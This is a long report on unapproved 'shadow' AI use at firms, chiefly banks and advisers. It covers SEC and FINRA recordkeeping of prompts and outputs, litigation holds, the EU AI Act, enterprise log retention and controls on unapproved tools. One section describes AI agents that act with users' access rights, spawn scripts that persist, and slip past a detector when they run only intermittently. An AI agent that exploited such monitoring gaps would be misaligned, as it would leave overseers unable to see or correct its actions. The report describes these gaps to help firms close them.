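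#### The result returns to an approved channel

Suppose a banker asks a personal chatbot account to draft a counter-offer on a bond, then copies the draft into the bank's email system and sends it. The bank's archive now has the offer, the recipient and the time. This is a much better record than a trade agreed on WhatsApp would leave, because the part that binds the bank is on file.

The archive doesn't show what the banker told the chatbot or whether anyone checked its arithmetic. In an August 2026 Advisor Perspectives opinion piece about investment advisers, Dan Zimon argues that the reasoning behind the advice has gone off-channel. If a client later complains about a recommendation, the firm can produce the recommendation but may struggle to explain it. Zimon builds tools for documenting such decisions, so he has an interest in making the gap sound serious. The gap is also old, because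 advisers have always done some of their thinking in their heads or on scrap paper. The difference now is that a detailed written version of the reasoning exists, but the firm doesn't have it.

Unsanctioned AI use is also harder to detect than unrecorded WhatsApp messages, because a banker who uses a chatbot has no reason to write a giveaway phrase such as "I'll WhatsApp you". The only visible sign may be an unusually polished email.

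#### AI arrives inside approved software

Unlike WhatsApp, AI can appear as a new feature in software a bank already uses. Debevoise mentions the assistants in Zoom and Microsoft Teams and those built into phones. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, lists both embedded features and personal accounts among the routes that make AI use harder for organisations to see and audit.

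Staff who get a decent assistant inside software they already use have less reason to look elsewhere, and the firm already has a contract with the vendor. But an update can turn on a feature that the firm has never reviewed. An employee who clicks "summarise" in an approved program has good reason to think it's allowed, even if the compliance department has never heard of it. This blurs the line between sanctioned and unsanctioned use, which was clear for WhatsApp, and makes survey answers about "unapproved tools" less reliable.

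#### Agents act

Unlike chatbots and messaging apps, which produce text, an AI agent can also take actions. Canale and Soulis define an agent as software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out on the user's computer. It works with the user's own access rights, so if a banker can change a client's details or delete a folder, the banker's agent may be able to as well. An agent's mistake can therefore alter a client's account, while losing a WhatsApp message doesn't alter the trade it described.

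Agents are also harder to find than chatbots. An employee who pastes text into a chatbot usually does so in a browser, where the firm's network controls can detect it. An agent may be a script of a few dozen lines that connects to an AI service in the background. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on 12 artificial agents on a single workstation. It detected every agent in most runs, but an agent that worked only intermittently was caught in only about one scan in three. For some AI services, the detector could identify the connection only for the one to five minutes that Windows stored the provider's name.

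Agents can also write scripts and install programs that keep running afterwards, and Canale and Soulis argue that this could make unapproved technology grow exponentially. They derive this from a simple model, not from measurements, and the result holds only if agents create such programs faster than the firm removes them. Even without exponential growth, agents make the problem harder, because a firm can simply close an unapproved chatbot account, but when it finds an unapproved agent it also has to work out what the agent changed.

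#### Most industries have no recordkeeping rule

A manufacturer whose engineers use personal chatbots has usually not broken a rule merely by lacking copies of their prompts, which makes compliance easier.

But without a rule, nobody is likely to investigate. No regulator has sampled AI use the way the SEC sampled staff phones, which is why so much of the evidence comes from vendors' surveys. Employers outside finance also have less reason to spend money on the problem before something goes wrong.

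Strict rules do not seem to have made financial staff more careful with AI so far. Employees in finance and insurance were among the heaviest users of AI in the Melbourne survey. After accounting for how often people used AI, the researchers found no differences between industries in inappropriate or complacent use. Their samples were not representative of each industry, so they could have missed a modest difference.

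### The predictions and the evidence

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use continues under bans | Humlum and Vestergaard: use at about a third of the usual rate where employers prohibit it | True, but bans deter many people |
| A good approved tool reduces unapproved use | Humlum and Vestergaard: daily Copilot users are less likely than daily Gemini users to use ChatGPT too. Fortune: personal use continues at most firms with subscriptions | Plausible, but nobody has measured it properly |
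| Senior staff do it too | University of Melbourne and KPMG: managers report somewhat more misuse, and high earners break AI policies more often. Journal of Accountancy: 93% of executives and senior managers use unapproved tools | Probably true, though the 93% is unreliable |
| Training alone does little | University of Melbourne and KPMG: 63% of trained staff report misuse, against 46% of untrained staff | True of general AI training, untested for training in the rules |
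| Staff conceal it | University of Melbourne and KPMG: 61% of AI users have avoided revealing their use | True, but often because of embarrassment |

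## Must firms keep what staff type into AI tools?

A bank that moves its staff onto an enterprise AI tool gets a log of their prompts and outputs. Neither of the SEC's main recordkeeping rules mentions AI, so the bank has to work out from rules about letters and messages whether it must keep that log.

Both rules cover communications that a firm sends or receives. In *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (2024), Kumayama, Michael and colleagues at the law firm Skadden conclude from this wording that the rules probably don't cover text that a program generates and only stores. If someone then emails the text or posts it in a chat, the firm must treat it like any other message. The lawyers were writing about the assistants in Zoom and Microsoft software. No court appears to have tested their reading on AI text, and it works better for some uses than for others.

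### An email that a chatbot drafted

Suppose an adviser has a chatbot draft an email recommending that a client sell some bonds, corrects one figure, and sends it from the firm's account. Regardless of who drafted the email, an investment advisory firm must keep it because it contains a recommendation, and a broker-dealer must keep it because it concerns the firm's securities business. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA (2026) states that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI generates them.

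The rules are less clear about the prompt and the discarded drafts. Skadden's reading is more sensible than a literal one, which might cover them because the adviser sent text to another company's computer and received a reply. Read that way, the rules would also require a firm to keep every sentence that an employee types into an online word processor and then deletes. But under Skadden's reading, a firm could discard a prompt such as "she wants to be out by Friday", which may be the only written trace of what the client asked for.

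Rule 17a-4 also requires broker-dealers to keep any approvals of the messages they send. If the compliance department uses an AI tool to review and clear an outgoing email, the tool's output may be the approval, and the firm would be wise to keep it.

### A meeting transcript and summary

Suppose the client and the adviser discuss the bonds on a video call, and the software produces a transcript and a one-page summary. The rules usually don't require a record of the conversation itself. Kumayama and colleagues think that producing a transcript and summary doesn't change this, as long as both stay in the meeting software.

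Once somebody emails the summary, a broker-dealer must keep it if it concerns the firm's business. An adviser must keep it if it covers one of the subjects in Rule 204-2, such as advice or an order, but not if it only gives the date of the next call.

Some AI tools can email a summary of a call to everyone who attended as soon as it ends. A firm that leaves this setting on creates records without anyone deciding to, and some of them will be wrong. If a client said she might sell but the summary records her as agreeing to sell, the firm must keep that false account.

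A summary saved in a shared folder is harder to classify. Nobody has sent it, but if ten colleagues open it and act on it, it serves the same purpose as an internal memo. Rule 17a-4 expressly covers inter-office memoranda, so a broker-dealer has less reason than an adviser to assume it need not keep a document that was only stored.

### A recommendation with nothing in writing

An analyst pastes three companies' accounts into a chatbot, asks which company is most likely to default on its bonds, and tells a portfolio manager the answer in person. On Skadden's reading, neither a broker-dealer nor an adviser has to keep the chatbot exchange, because nobody sent the manager anything.

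Dan Zimon takes a stricter view of advisers' duties in his Advisor Perspectives piece. He argues that when prompts or outputs contain written communications about advice, the firm must determine whether it has to preserve them as records. He also thinks the recordkeeping rule and the adviser's duty of care together mean a firm should be able to reconstruct the basis for a recommendation.

This is good advice, but it relies on too broad a reading of the communications rule. The rule requires an adviser to keep certain messages, but it doesn't require the adviser to write down its reasoning.

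The situation is probably not rare. Zimon selected 28 advisers because their public brochures discussed AI, and 11 of them described using it in recommendations, ratings, allocation or portfolio construction. He did not choose them at random, so his sample can't be used to estimate how common such use is among advisers generally.

Other recordkeeping duties can apply even when nobody sends anything. Rule 204-2 requires advisers to keep the working papers behind performance figures they advertise. If the analyst had used the chatbot to calculate a fund's past returns for a brochure, the firm might have to keep that calculation.

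### A message from an AI agent

If an AI agent texts a client to recommend a bond, the firm has sent that message, even if no employee wrote or saw it. A broker-dealer must keep the text because it concerns the firm's business, and an adviser must keep it because it contains a recommendation. The same tests apply to the client's reply.

Firms also have to decide how to supervise such messages. FINRA's rules treat a written message to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days as correspondence. If it goes to more than 25, it is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must generally approve before the firm uses it. An agent that sends the same bond recommendation to 20 customers on Monday and another ten on Thursday has therefore sent a retail communication, perhaps before any supervisor noticed.

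FINRA accepts that the speed and volume of AI messages make this requirement hard to apply. It has proposed letting firms set out in written procedures which retail communications need approval first, as long as they keep evidence of following them. The comment period closed in September 2026.

Advisers have less guidance. In *Remarks To The American Bar Association's Federal Regulation Of Securities Committee*, Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees advisers, asked without answering whether an AI agent's output is marketing material or investment advice, when the agent itself would need to register, and who is liable if its advice is bad (Daly, 2025).

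It is also unclear how much of the agent's earlier work a firm must keep. Before texting the client, the agent may have read her portfolio, looked up a price, and drafted and rejected two other messages. None of this went to her, so on Skadden's reading the firm could delete it. But if the text was mistaken, the log may be the only way to find out whether the agent misread the portfolio or looked up the wrong bond, whereas an employee could explain what went wrong. The firm therefore has a strong reason to keep the log, whether or not a rule requires it.

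### SIFMA's proposed exclusion

In its October 2025 letter, SIFMA asked the SEC to exempt all AI tool inputs and outputs from the recordkeeping rules, along with AI-generated meeting transcripts and summaries. It argued that inputs and outputs are not communications between "natural persons" (human beings) and that firms do not exchange them with human customers or other firms.

This is a fair description of the analyst's private prompts but not of the agent's text, which is AI output that a human customer receives.

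SIFMA's draft rule for broker-dealers does not mention AI inputs and outputs, but it would exclude them because it would cover outside messages only if they pass between the firm's registered staff and either human customers or other broker-dealers. The table compares the likely results for a broker-dealer.

| Text | Current rule | SIFMA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's prompt asking for a client email | Probably no need to keep | No need to keep |
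| The finished email, which the broker sends | Keep | Keep |
| An AI meeting summary that the broker emails to the client | Keep | Arguably no need to keep, because the draft excludes digitally created summaries of conversations |
| An agent's text recommending a bond to a client | Keep | Arguably no need to keep, because the agent is not a registered person |
| Messages in which the firm's agent and the client's agent agree a price | Keep | Probably no need to keep, because there is no human at either end |

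The last two rows show the draft's most serious weakness, because a firm could stop keeping records of its recommendations to clients by having an AI agent send them. SIFMA may not have intended this. The SEC could prevent it by excluding private prompts but still covering every relevant message a firm sends to a client, however the firm produced it.

SIFMA's draft for advisers comes closer to this. Its main clause covers written communications that the adviser sends to a human client, whether or not a registered person sends them. But it would leave out messages to a client's AI agent.

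### What FINRA and the SEC have said

FINRA treats its rules as technology-neutral, so a firm has the same duties whether or not it uses AI. It took this position in Regulatory Notice 24-09 in June 2024 and repeated it in Notice 26-14. The principle works well for messages to clients, but it does not settle whether a prompt is a communication, because nobody had to ask that about older technology.

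FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, is more specific. It suggests firms consider storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version they used, so they can hold people accountable and trace faults. This is guidance on supervising AI, and a firm that does not follow it has not necessarily broken a recordkeeping rule.

Daly, an SEC official, admits that the agency's rules are unclear. He said that the adviser rule reflects a "paper-based mindset", as if advisers still recommended shares by letter and clients wrote back. Choe and Patrone report that he also recognises that AI-generated records have added to the confusion over electronic communications. In February 2026, according to JD Supra, he called the SEC's efforts since 2005 to modernise its technology rules "a lost generation of limited progress". These are Daly's own views and not necessarily the Commission's,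 so a firm can't treat them as permission to delete anything.

The SEC once proposed requiring records specifically for AI. Its 2023 proposal on predictive analytics would have made firms document how they tested such tools, how they resolved conflicts of interest, and when they overrode them, as Kumayama and colleagues explain. The SEC has since formally withdrawn the proposal.

The SEC's 2026 agenda is vaguer. The planned changes to the adviser rule would "account for certain technological developments since the rule was adopted", according to Securities Law Blog's *The SEC'S 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The SEC labels its plans for both recordkeeping rules deregulatory, which suggests to Sidley that it intends to narrow them. But there is no sign of either proposal yet, so firms don't know how the SEC would treat prompts, summaries or agents.

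The agenda may also be a poor guide to what the SEC eventually proposes. It described amending the rule on advisers' political contributions to reduce compliance burdens, but by November 2026 SIFMA was commenting on an SEC proposal to rescind the rule.

### AI chats in lawsuits

Any company in the US must preserve relevant chats once it expects a lawsuit, as Google had to, and this duty can cover conversations with AI. If a manufacturer's engineer asked a chatbot whether a brake design was safe, and the brakes later failed, an injured driver's lawyers would want to see the exchange. The company can suspend deletion on an enterprise account, but if the engineer used a consumer tool, the company has to find that out and then rely on the engineer not to delete the chat.

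A court can also order the AI provider to keep chats. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers had brought against the company. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but under the order it had to save them indefinitely. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

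OpenAI's duty to save new chats under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If a banker had pasted a client's portfolio into a personal account in the summer of 2025 and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would still have had a copy. The bank could not have checked whether the chat still existed, because it had no contract with OpenAI for that account.

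#### Are the chats privileged?

Privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that it did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with a consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The defendant had used it on his own initiative to prepare his defence, and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave users no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He suggested that he might have ruled differently if a lawyer had directed the defendant to use the tool.

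The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff who was representing herself. The judge relied on a separate protection for work that a party prepares for a lawsuit. A party generally loses this protection by revealing the work to an opponent, and the judge did not think that typing it into ChatGPT counted as revealing it to an opponent.

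The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different protections and only one of the litigants had a lawyer. Neither binds other courts. *Heppner* is more worrying for employees, because a manager who uses a personal chatbot account to ask whether the company has broken the law may be creating evidence for the other side. Chats with an enterprise tool that has strict confidentiality terms, used at a lawyer's request, should have a better chance of protection, but neither case tested that.

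### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act directly requires organisations to keep logs if they use "high-risk" AI systems, for example to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules must store these logs with the documents they already keep under financial services law.

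This duty was to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The duty to keep logs depends on what the organisation uses the AI system for. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants will have to keep logs, but a banker who asks a chatbot to polish an email will usually not be using a high-risk system. The American rules would often give the opposite result. They cover the email once the banker sends it, but they don't require a log merely because an AI system made an important decision about someone.

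### The case against keeping everything

A cautious firm might respond to this uncertainty by keeping every prompt and output. Storing the text need not cost much. If 1,000 employees each had 20 exchanges with a chatbot a day over 250 working days, they would produce 5 million exchanges a year. Storing those would cost $25,000 at half a cent each, which is roughly what the largest bill in SIFMA's survey might work out to per message.

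Reading the exchanges costs far more. If 1% of them were relevant to a lawsuit and a lawyer spent a minute on each, the review would take more than 800 hours. Agents would add to the volume, because one task can involve dozens of logged steps. Advisers in a small SIFMA survey already spend between about $500,000 and more than $10 million a year storing communications, but the survey did not cover AI logs.

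If prompts were required records, a broker-dealer also could not simply leave them on the AI provider's servers. Rule 17a-4 requires an outside company that stores a firm's records to file a promise with the SEC to hand over the records on request. According to SIFMA, some cloud providers refuse, partly because they designed their services so that they can't read customers' data. The firm would need a provider that agreed, or a second copy in an archive that met the rule.

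Archiving every prompt would also make a breach like TeleMessage's more damaging. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Supports Modernizing Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), the joint letter with the Investment Company Institute, warns that AI increases the amount and variety of data at risk. Prompts can be more sensitive than emails, because people paste in whole documents and ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

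That embarrassment could also defeat the purpose of the archive. An analyst who knows that compliance staff may read every prompt might use a personal account to ask what a convertible bond is, and then find it easier to ask about a client there too. In the cost-benefit model of the banker's choice, permanent logging counts against using the approved tool. Nobody seems to have measured how many employees avoid the tool for this reason.

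A firm can avoid much of this by keeping different material for different periods. Existing rules require it to keep AI-written messages to clients. If an AI agent contacts clients, the firm has good reason to keep the agent's logs for as long as the messages. It could delete routine prompts after a few months unless a lawsuit or investigation requires them.

Zimon, who builds tools for this kind of record, suggests documenting each recommendation on a single page with the adviser's question, the tool's suggestion, the risks the review raised, any risks the adviser overrode and why, and a dated sign-off. A client's lawyer or an examiner would probably learn more from that page than from 40 pages of chat. But the page depends on the adviser being honest about how the decision was made, so a firm might also keep the underlying chat for as long as a client could reasonably be expected to complain.

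Whatever a firm decides, its written policy should promise no more than it will do. Senvest had a policy of keeping every electronic message, and the SEC used that policy against it. An adviser that promises to archive every prompt while its staff use personal accounts would be taking the same risk.

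## Which controls bring AI use into approved, recorded tools?

Once a firm has decided which prompts and outputs to keep, it has to get them into its archive. This should be easier than recording WhatsApp messages, because the provider of an enterprise AI tool already has the text and employees don't have to forward it. But a prompt can be lost at several points before it reaches the archive. Providers describe many of these points in their documentation.

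### One prompt's route to the archive

A banker might paste a client's message about bonds into a chatbot and ask for a polite counter-offer. The firm first has to make sure the banker does this in a work account. OpenAI recommends in its ChatGPT Enterprise setup guide that a firm prove it controls its email domain, connect ChatGPT to the company's login system and synchronise accounts with the staff directory before inviting large numbers of people. Each prompt is then attached to an employee's name. The firm can also show staff its AI policy before they start.

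When a banker sends a prompt, the provider stores it and then the reply. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft copies both into a hidden folder in the banker's work mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. For Claude, Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* describes how a firm's software can retrieve each chat's text and timestamps, the attached files and the banker's email address.

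The provider may not keep its copy for long enough. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and advises firms that need them for longer to download them continuously. If the download connection fails on 1 March and nobody repairs it until 10 May, the firm can recover only the logs since 10 April and permanently loses the previous 40 days. Reconciling its records with the provider's each day, as with messages, would catch such a fault early.

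With Claude, the firm's software runs exports at intervals, each time requesting every chat that has changed since the last one. If a banker starts a chat at 10 a.m. and deletes it at 11, a midnight export will include the user and the times but not the title or text. An export that runs every ten minutes would probably have copied the text before the chat was deleted. ChatGPT's compliance logs should have less of this problem. A later update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes them as files that nobody can alter and that firms can download within minutes.

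ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise both keep chats indefinitely unless a user deletes them or the firm sets a limit. The shortest limit is 90 days for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, and 30 days for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. Claude's retention period runs from the last activity in a chat, and even opening the chat restarts it. A chat inside a project follows the project's limit, so a firm that sets 90 days for chats and nothing for projects will keep the project chats indefinitely, perhaps without realising it.

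A broker-dealer can't rely on an AI tool's retention settings to keep a record for three years, because users can delete their own chats. It has to copy the relevant chats into an archive that meets the storage rules. It can then set a short retention period for the provider's copy.

If the client later sues, the firm's lawyers will put a legal hold on the banker's material. In Copilot, the hold prevents permanent deletion for as long as it lasts, even if the banker deletes a prompt. Without a hold, under a 30-day policy, a prompt that the banker sends on day 1 and deletes on day 10 remains searchable until day 30, and Microsoft permanently deletes it some days later. With Claude, the firm can export the chats of everyone on hold, but the export won't include text from chats they have already deleted. Until the firm runs the export, preserving the evidence depends on the banker, as it depended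 on employees with Google's internal chats.

Someone then has to find the right prompt, and a keyword search in Microsoft's system returns only the messages that contain the keyword. If the banker typed "can we get her a better price?" and Copilot drafted a reply about bonds, a search for "bonds" returns the reply but not the question. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes a setting that also returns the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match.

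### What the logs leave out

A firm may mistake an audit log for a record of its staff's chats. According to Anthropic, Claude's audit log covers the past 180 days and excludes the titles and text of chats. Copilot's audit log records who used the tool and when, but not what they typed.

"Temporary" chats can still leave a record for the firm. In ChatGPT, they disappear from the user's history, but eligible Enterprise customers can export them for 30 days, whatever retention period they have chosen, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Administrators can also access Claude's incognito chats, according to Classmethod's *Claude Secret Chat and Data Governance* (2026). An employee who deletes an ordinary Claude chat may therefore leave less for the firm to find than one who uses incognito mode.

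Uploaded files are less likely to be preserved than the chats around them. In ChatGPT Enterprise, some files that users have not saved to their library can expire after 48 hours, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Claude keeps some Word, PowerPoint and PDF documents only as extracted text. If a banker uploads a slide with a chart of bond prices to Claude, the firm may later be able to recover the slide's words but not the chart the banker relied on.

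AI agents leave larger gaps in the record. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists what a firm can see when staff use Claude's agents, such as Claude Code, which writes software, and Cowork, which works with files on a user's computer. The transcript contains the user's requests, the actions Claude asked the computer to take and the text that came back. It doesn't contain images or show what else happened on the computer. If an agent starts a script that later changes 200 client files, the transcript may contain only the instruction that started the script.

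The firm also gets no transcript of Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, or that a developer runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic's compliance export used to leave out Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes adding them as closing a gap. A firm that set up its archive before they were added should check whether it is collecting the newly covered sessions.

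AI features inside other software often store their material separately from the software's other records. Copilot can turn an answer into a document called a Page, which it stores outside the user's mailbox, so a legal hold on the mailbox doesn't protect it. Copilot also saves "memories", facts about a user that it draws on in later chats, and neither legal holds nor retention policies cover these. ChatGPT's meeting recorder deletes the audio as soon as it has made a transcript, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. The firm doesn't have to store hours of speech, but nobody can check a disputed transcript against the recording.

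A firm that turns on recording after its staff have started work will also have a permanent gap in its records. Claude captures agent sessions on employees' computers only while the firm's compliance export is on. In a training course for administrators, Anthropic advises turning it on before anyone gets access. Because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control", Anthropic also advises naming the person who will read the records.

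### Storing nothing and keeping a record

Some firms worry more about what the provider keeps than about what they can retrieve. They can ask for zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither their prompts nor its answers. Hackers who break into the provider will not find the firm's prompts, and a court cannot make the provider hand them over. OpenAI says the 2025 order that made it preserve deleted chats did not affect these customers, because the company had stored nothing of theirs.

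But a firm can't export records the provider never stored. Anthropic leaves zero-retention sessions out of its compliance export. Onna, which sells software for collecting evidence, says the same employee can leave a full record or none, depending on which login they use. A bank's security team might therefore negotiate zero retention to protect client data while its compliance team assumes the provider is keeping a log.

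Providers also restrict when firms can choose zero retention. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it is not available for the ordinary Claude Enterprise chat window. Anthropic also normally requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models, although eligible organisations can use a newer arrangement that keeps the safety data in their own storage.

A firm can get both confidentiality and a record by doing the recording itself. The banker types into the firm's own chat program, which saves the prompt in the firm's archive and then sends a copy to the AI provider. The provider returns an answer and stores nothing. The program archives the answer and displays it to the banker. Because the provider keeps no copy, the program should not send prompts when the archive is down.

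With this design, the firm must build and maintain the program, and it loses features that depend on the provider storing data, such as reusing an uploaded file in later prompts. A small adviser may do better with an ordinary enterprise account, a short retention period and frequent exports.

### Controls on unapproved tools

Recording the approved tool doesn't stop staff from using others, so firms also try to limit which AI services staff can reach. The simplest method is to block a list of sites on company laptops and networks. A firm that uses ChatGPT Enterprise can't block ChatGPT entirely, so OpenAI offers a control that restricts staff to the workspaces the firm allows.

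A firm can also check data as it leaves. Software compares outgoing text with known patterns, such as account numbers, and, if it finds a match, warns the employee, blocks the transfer or alerts the security team. Microsoft, for example, offers a policy that detects sensitive information sent to AI services over the network. Such checks work best on data with a fixed format. A prompt such as "our biggest pension client wants to sell everything" contains no pattern to match, and a rule strict enough to stop it would also stop many harmless prompts.

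Compliance managers seem to find AI use difficult to monitor. In Theta Lake's survey of financial firms, 45% of respondents reported difficulty detecting whether AI output had exposed confidential data, and 41% were concerned about identifying risky user behaviour, English reports. Theta Lake sells software for these problems, and the survey measured managers' concerns, not how often data leaked.

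The third method is a gateway, a company server through which staff reach every permitted AI model. It can log each prompt, remove client names and block a request before any data leaves the firm. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes a similar check for Claude, in which the customer's server inspects each prompt and can reject it before Claude answers.

Microsoft's retention tools can cover prompts to consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek if the firm has a policy that collects them. This gives the firm a record of some unsanctioned use, but also copies of any private questions its staff ask on work computers.

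None of these controls covers a personal phone on a mobile network. Bankers used that gap to get around the bans on WhatsApp, but it may matter less for AI. A client's text arrives on the banker's phone and is easiest to answer there. Work with a chatbot more often starts with a document on the company laptop and ends with a draft that the employee needs on the same laptop. In the cost-benefit model of the banker's choice, blocking a site on the laptop makes the unapproved tool more awkward to use, which gives a good approved tool on that laptop an advantage. The advantage is smaller for short questions and for meetings, where the phone is already on the table.

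Instead of blocking unapproved chatbots, firms could ask employees to confirm that they want to use one. Requests for confirmation worked best in Glassman and colleagues' study of personal browsing. An employee who opens an unapproved chatbot could see a page that names the approved one and offers a choice between the two. This would also help employees who didn't know the rule, but nobody seems to have tested it with AI tools.

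### JPMorgan, Walmart and Samsung

JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. In *A major bank has banned ChatGPT*, Estrada (2023) asked whether other companies should follow. In a survey by Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI applications at least temporarily (cited by OODA Loop).

JPMorgan then built its own assistant, LLM Suite, which gives employees access to other companies' models, starting with OpenAI's. By July 2024 about 50,000 of the bank's 240,000 employees had access, according to Fortune (2024), and by August more than 60,000 did, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street's AI productivity war* (2024). So eighteen months after restricting ChatGPT, the bank was giving a quarter of its staff the technology behind it through a program the bank controlled.

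The other three-quarters were still waiting. The banker's cost-benefit model suggests that a restriction is weakest at this stage, because staff can see how useful the technology is but have no approved way to use it. Some may already be used to a personal account. A firm that plans to provide a tool eventually therefore has good reason to do so before or alongside a ban.

JPMorgan could have measured whether LLM Suite reduced unapproved use, because it introduced the tool a few groups at a time. Its asset and wealth management division got access in July 2024, while other staff had to wait. If its network logged attempts to open blocked chatbots, the bank could have compared the two groups. Suppose attempts fell by 60% in asset and wealth management and by 10% in divisions still waiting. The tool would then probably account for most of the fall in asset and wealth management, although the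 comparison would miss anything staff did on their phones. JPMorgan does not appear to have published such figures.

PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the bank was advising workers to think twice about how they used AI. In September LeMagIT (2026) reported that the bank had about a thousand uses for AI, of which only 5% had a "significant" impact. A bank may reasonably want to cut wasteful use, but doing so could push some work back onto personal accounts. ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, lets firms set monthly limits for each user. An employee who reaches the limit on the 20th has no approved tool for the rest of the month, but can still use a personal account on their phone.

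Walmart also moved from restricting generative AI to providing an internal assistant, according to OODA Loop. Samsung banned such tools in 2023 after employees uploaded source code, then announced its own model, Gauss, that November. Like JPMorgan, neither company seems to have published figures on unapproved use before and after the change. All three companies decided that restriction alone was not worth keeping, but the number of people with access to an approved tool doesn't show whether they stopped using personal accounts.

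### Giving staff reasons to use the approved tool

Staff at a firm with a good AI tool can still turn to personal accounts if they need a feature the tool lacks and can't get another one approved in time, such as when a pitch is due on Friday and the approval committee meets next month. The firm could promise a decision within, say, five working days and let staff try the new tool with public information in the meantime. Debevoise similarly recommends a monitored pilot for AI meeting software, starting with low-risk meetings such as technology training and with clear rules on who may use the software and for what. The advice is sensible and comes from lawyers who worked on the messaging cases, but Debevoise gives no figures on whether following it reduces unapproved use.

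A firm might learn which AI tools its staff want by offering an amnesty. It could give employees a month to list, without punishment, the AI services they have used for work, and then approve the popular ones or offer a substitute. The main difficulty is that forgiving employees doesn't release the firm from its duties to other people. If an analyst admits to pasting a client's portfolio into a personal account, the firm may have to tell the client or a regulator. It should explain this before anyone comes forward, because an employee who feels tricked won't come forward again. The messaging cases offer little guidance on amnesties, because the FCA did not count how many breaches bankers had disclosed themselves.

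Managers can help by using the approved tool openly, since some employees hide their AI use out of embarrassment. A manager who tells the team that Claude wrote the first draft of a memo, and that two of the draft's figures were wrong, removes some of the stigma and shows the team that Claude's work needs checking. The Danish figures on employer encouragement support this in general, but the survey did not separate a manager's example from an official announcement.

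Penalties should probably depend on the harm. If a firm gives the same warning to someone who asked a personal chatbot for a synonym and someone who uploaded 500 client records, staff have little reason to avoid the more serious breach and good reason to hide both. A firm could reserve serious penalties for exposing confidential data or lying about it, and respond to smaller lapses by pointing people to the approved tool. That rule would be easier to remember, and it resembles FINRA's practice of punishing concealment more severely than the messages themselves.

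#### Monitoring and candid use

Employees may avoid an approved tool because their employer can read what they enter. OpenAI tells people with a work account that their organisation's administrator may be able to access, export and audit their data. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that until May 2026 OpenAI stated in its enterprise privacy terms that only users could view their own conversations. OpenAI now states that administrators can view, export and delete them. It had offered compliance exports since 2024, so the new wording may partly describe access that employers already had.

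It is fair to tell employees this, but they may then take awkward questions elsewhere. Those could include the questions a firm would most like them to ask in a safe place, such as "have I broken the client's confidentiality?" Monitoring could also reduce goodwill toward the firm, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' study of web use, although people may object more or less to having their prompts read than to having their web use monitored.

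A firm can reduce the problem by storing every prompt automatically but letting investigators open an employee's chats only for a stated reason, such as a client complaint or an alert about leaked data. It would also record each time they did so. A broker-dealer would still have to review some of the messages its staff send to clients, but it could do that without reading all the drafts. An employee's question about convertible bonds would then probably stay unread, though staff might not believe that.

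### Privacy law and works councils

In some countries, the law bars firms from logging everything. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting employees' personal data, must tell them what it collects, and may keep the data only as long as necessary. A bank's recordkeeping duty can justify keeping a message to a client, but the bank would struggle to justify keeping an employee's question about sick leave for six years, which is Claude's default retention period for agent sessions on employees' own machines.

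Employers also have to warn employees properly about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a chat account. One reason was that the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. A banner that mentions "monitoring" may not be enough if compliance staff can read every prompt in full.

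In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This rule probably covers an enterprise AI tool that logs prompts under employees' names. One works council tried to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The Hamburg Labour Court rejected its request in January 2024, partly because the employer couldn't see what employees typed and so wasn't monitoring them.

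A firm that wants records may therefore spend months negotiating with staff representatives over a tool it can log, even though unlogged tools face fewer legal obstacles. But the negotiation can produce an agreement that limits who may read prompts and for what purpose. This gives staff a firmer assurance than a manager's promise, because their representatives can enforce it.

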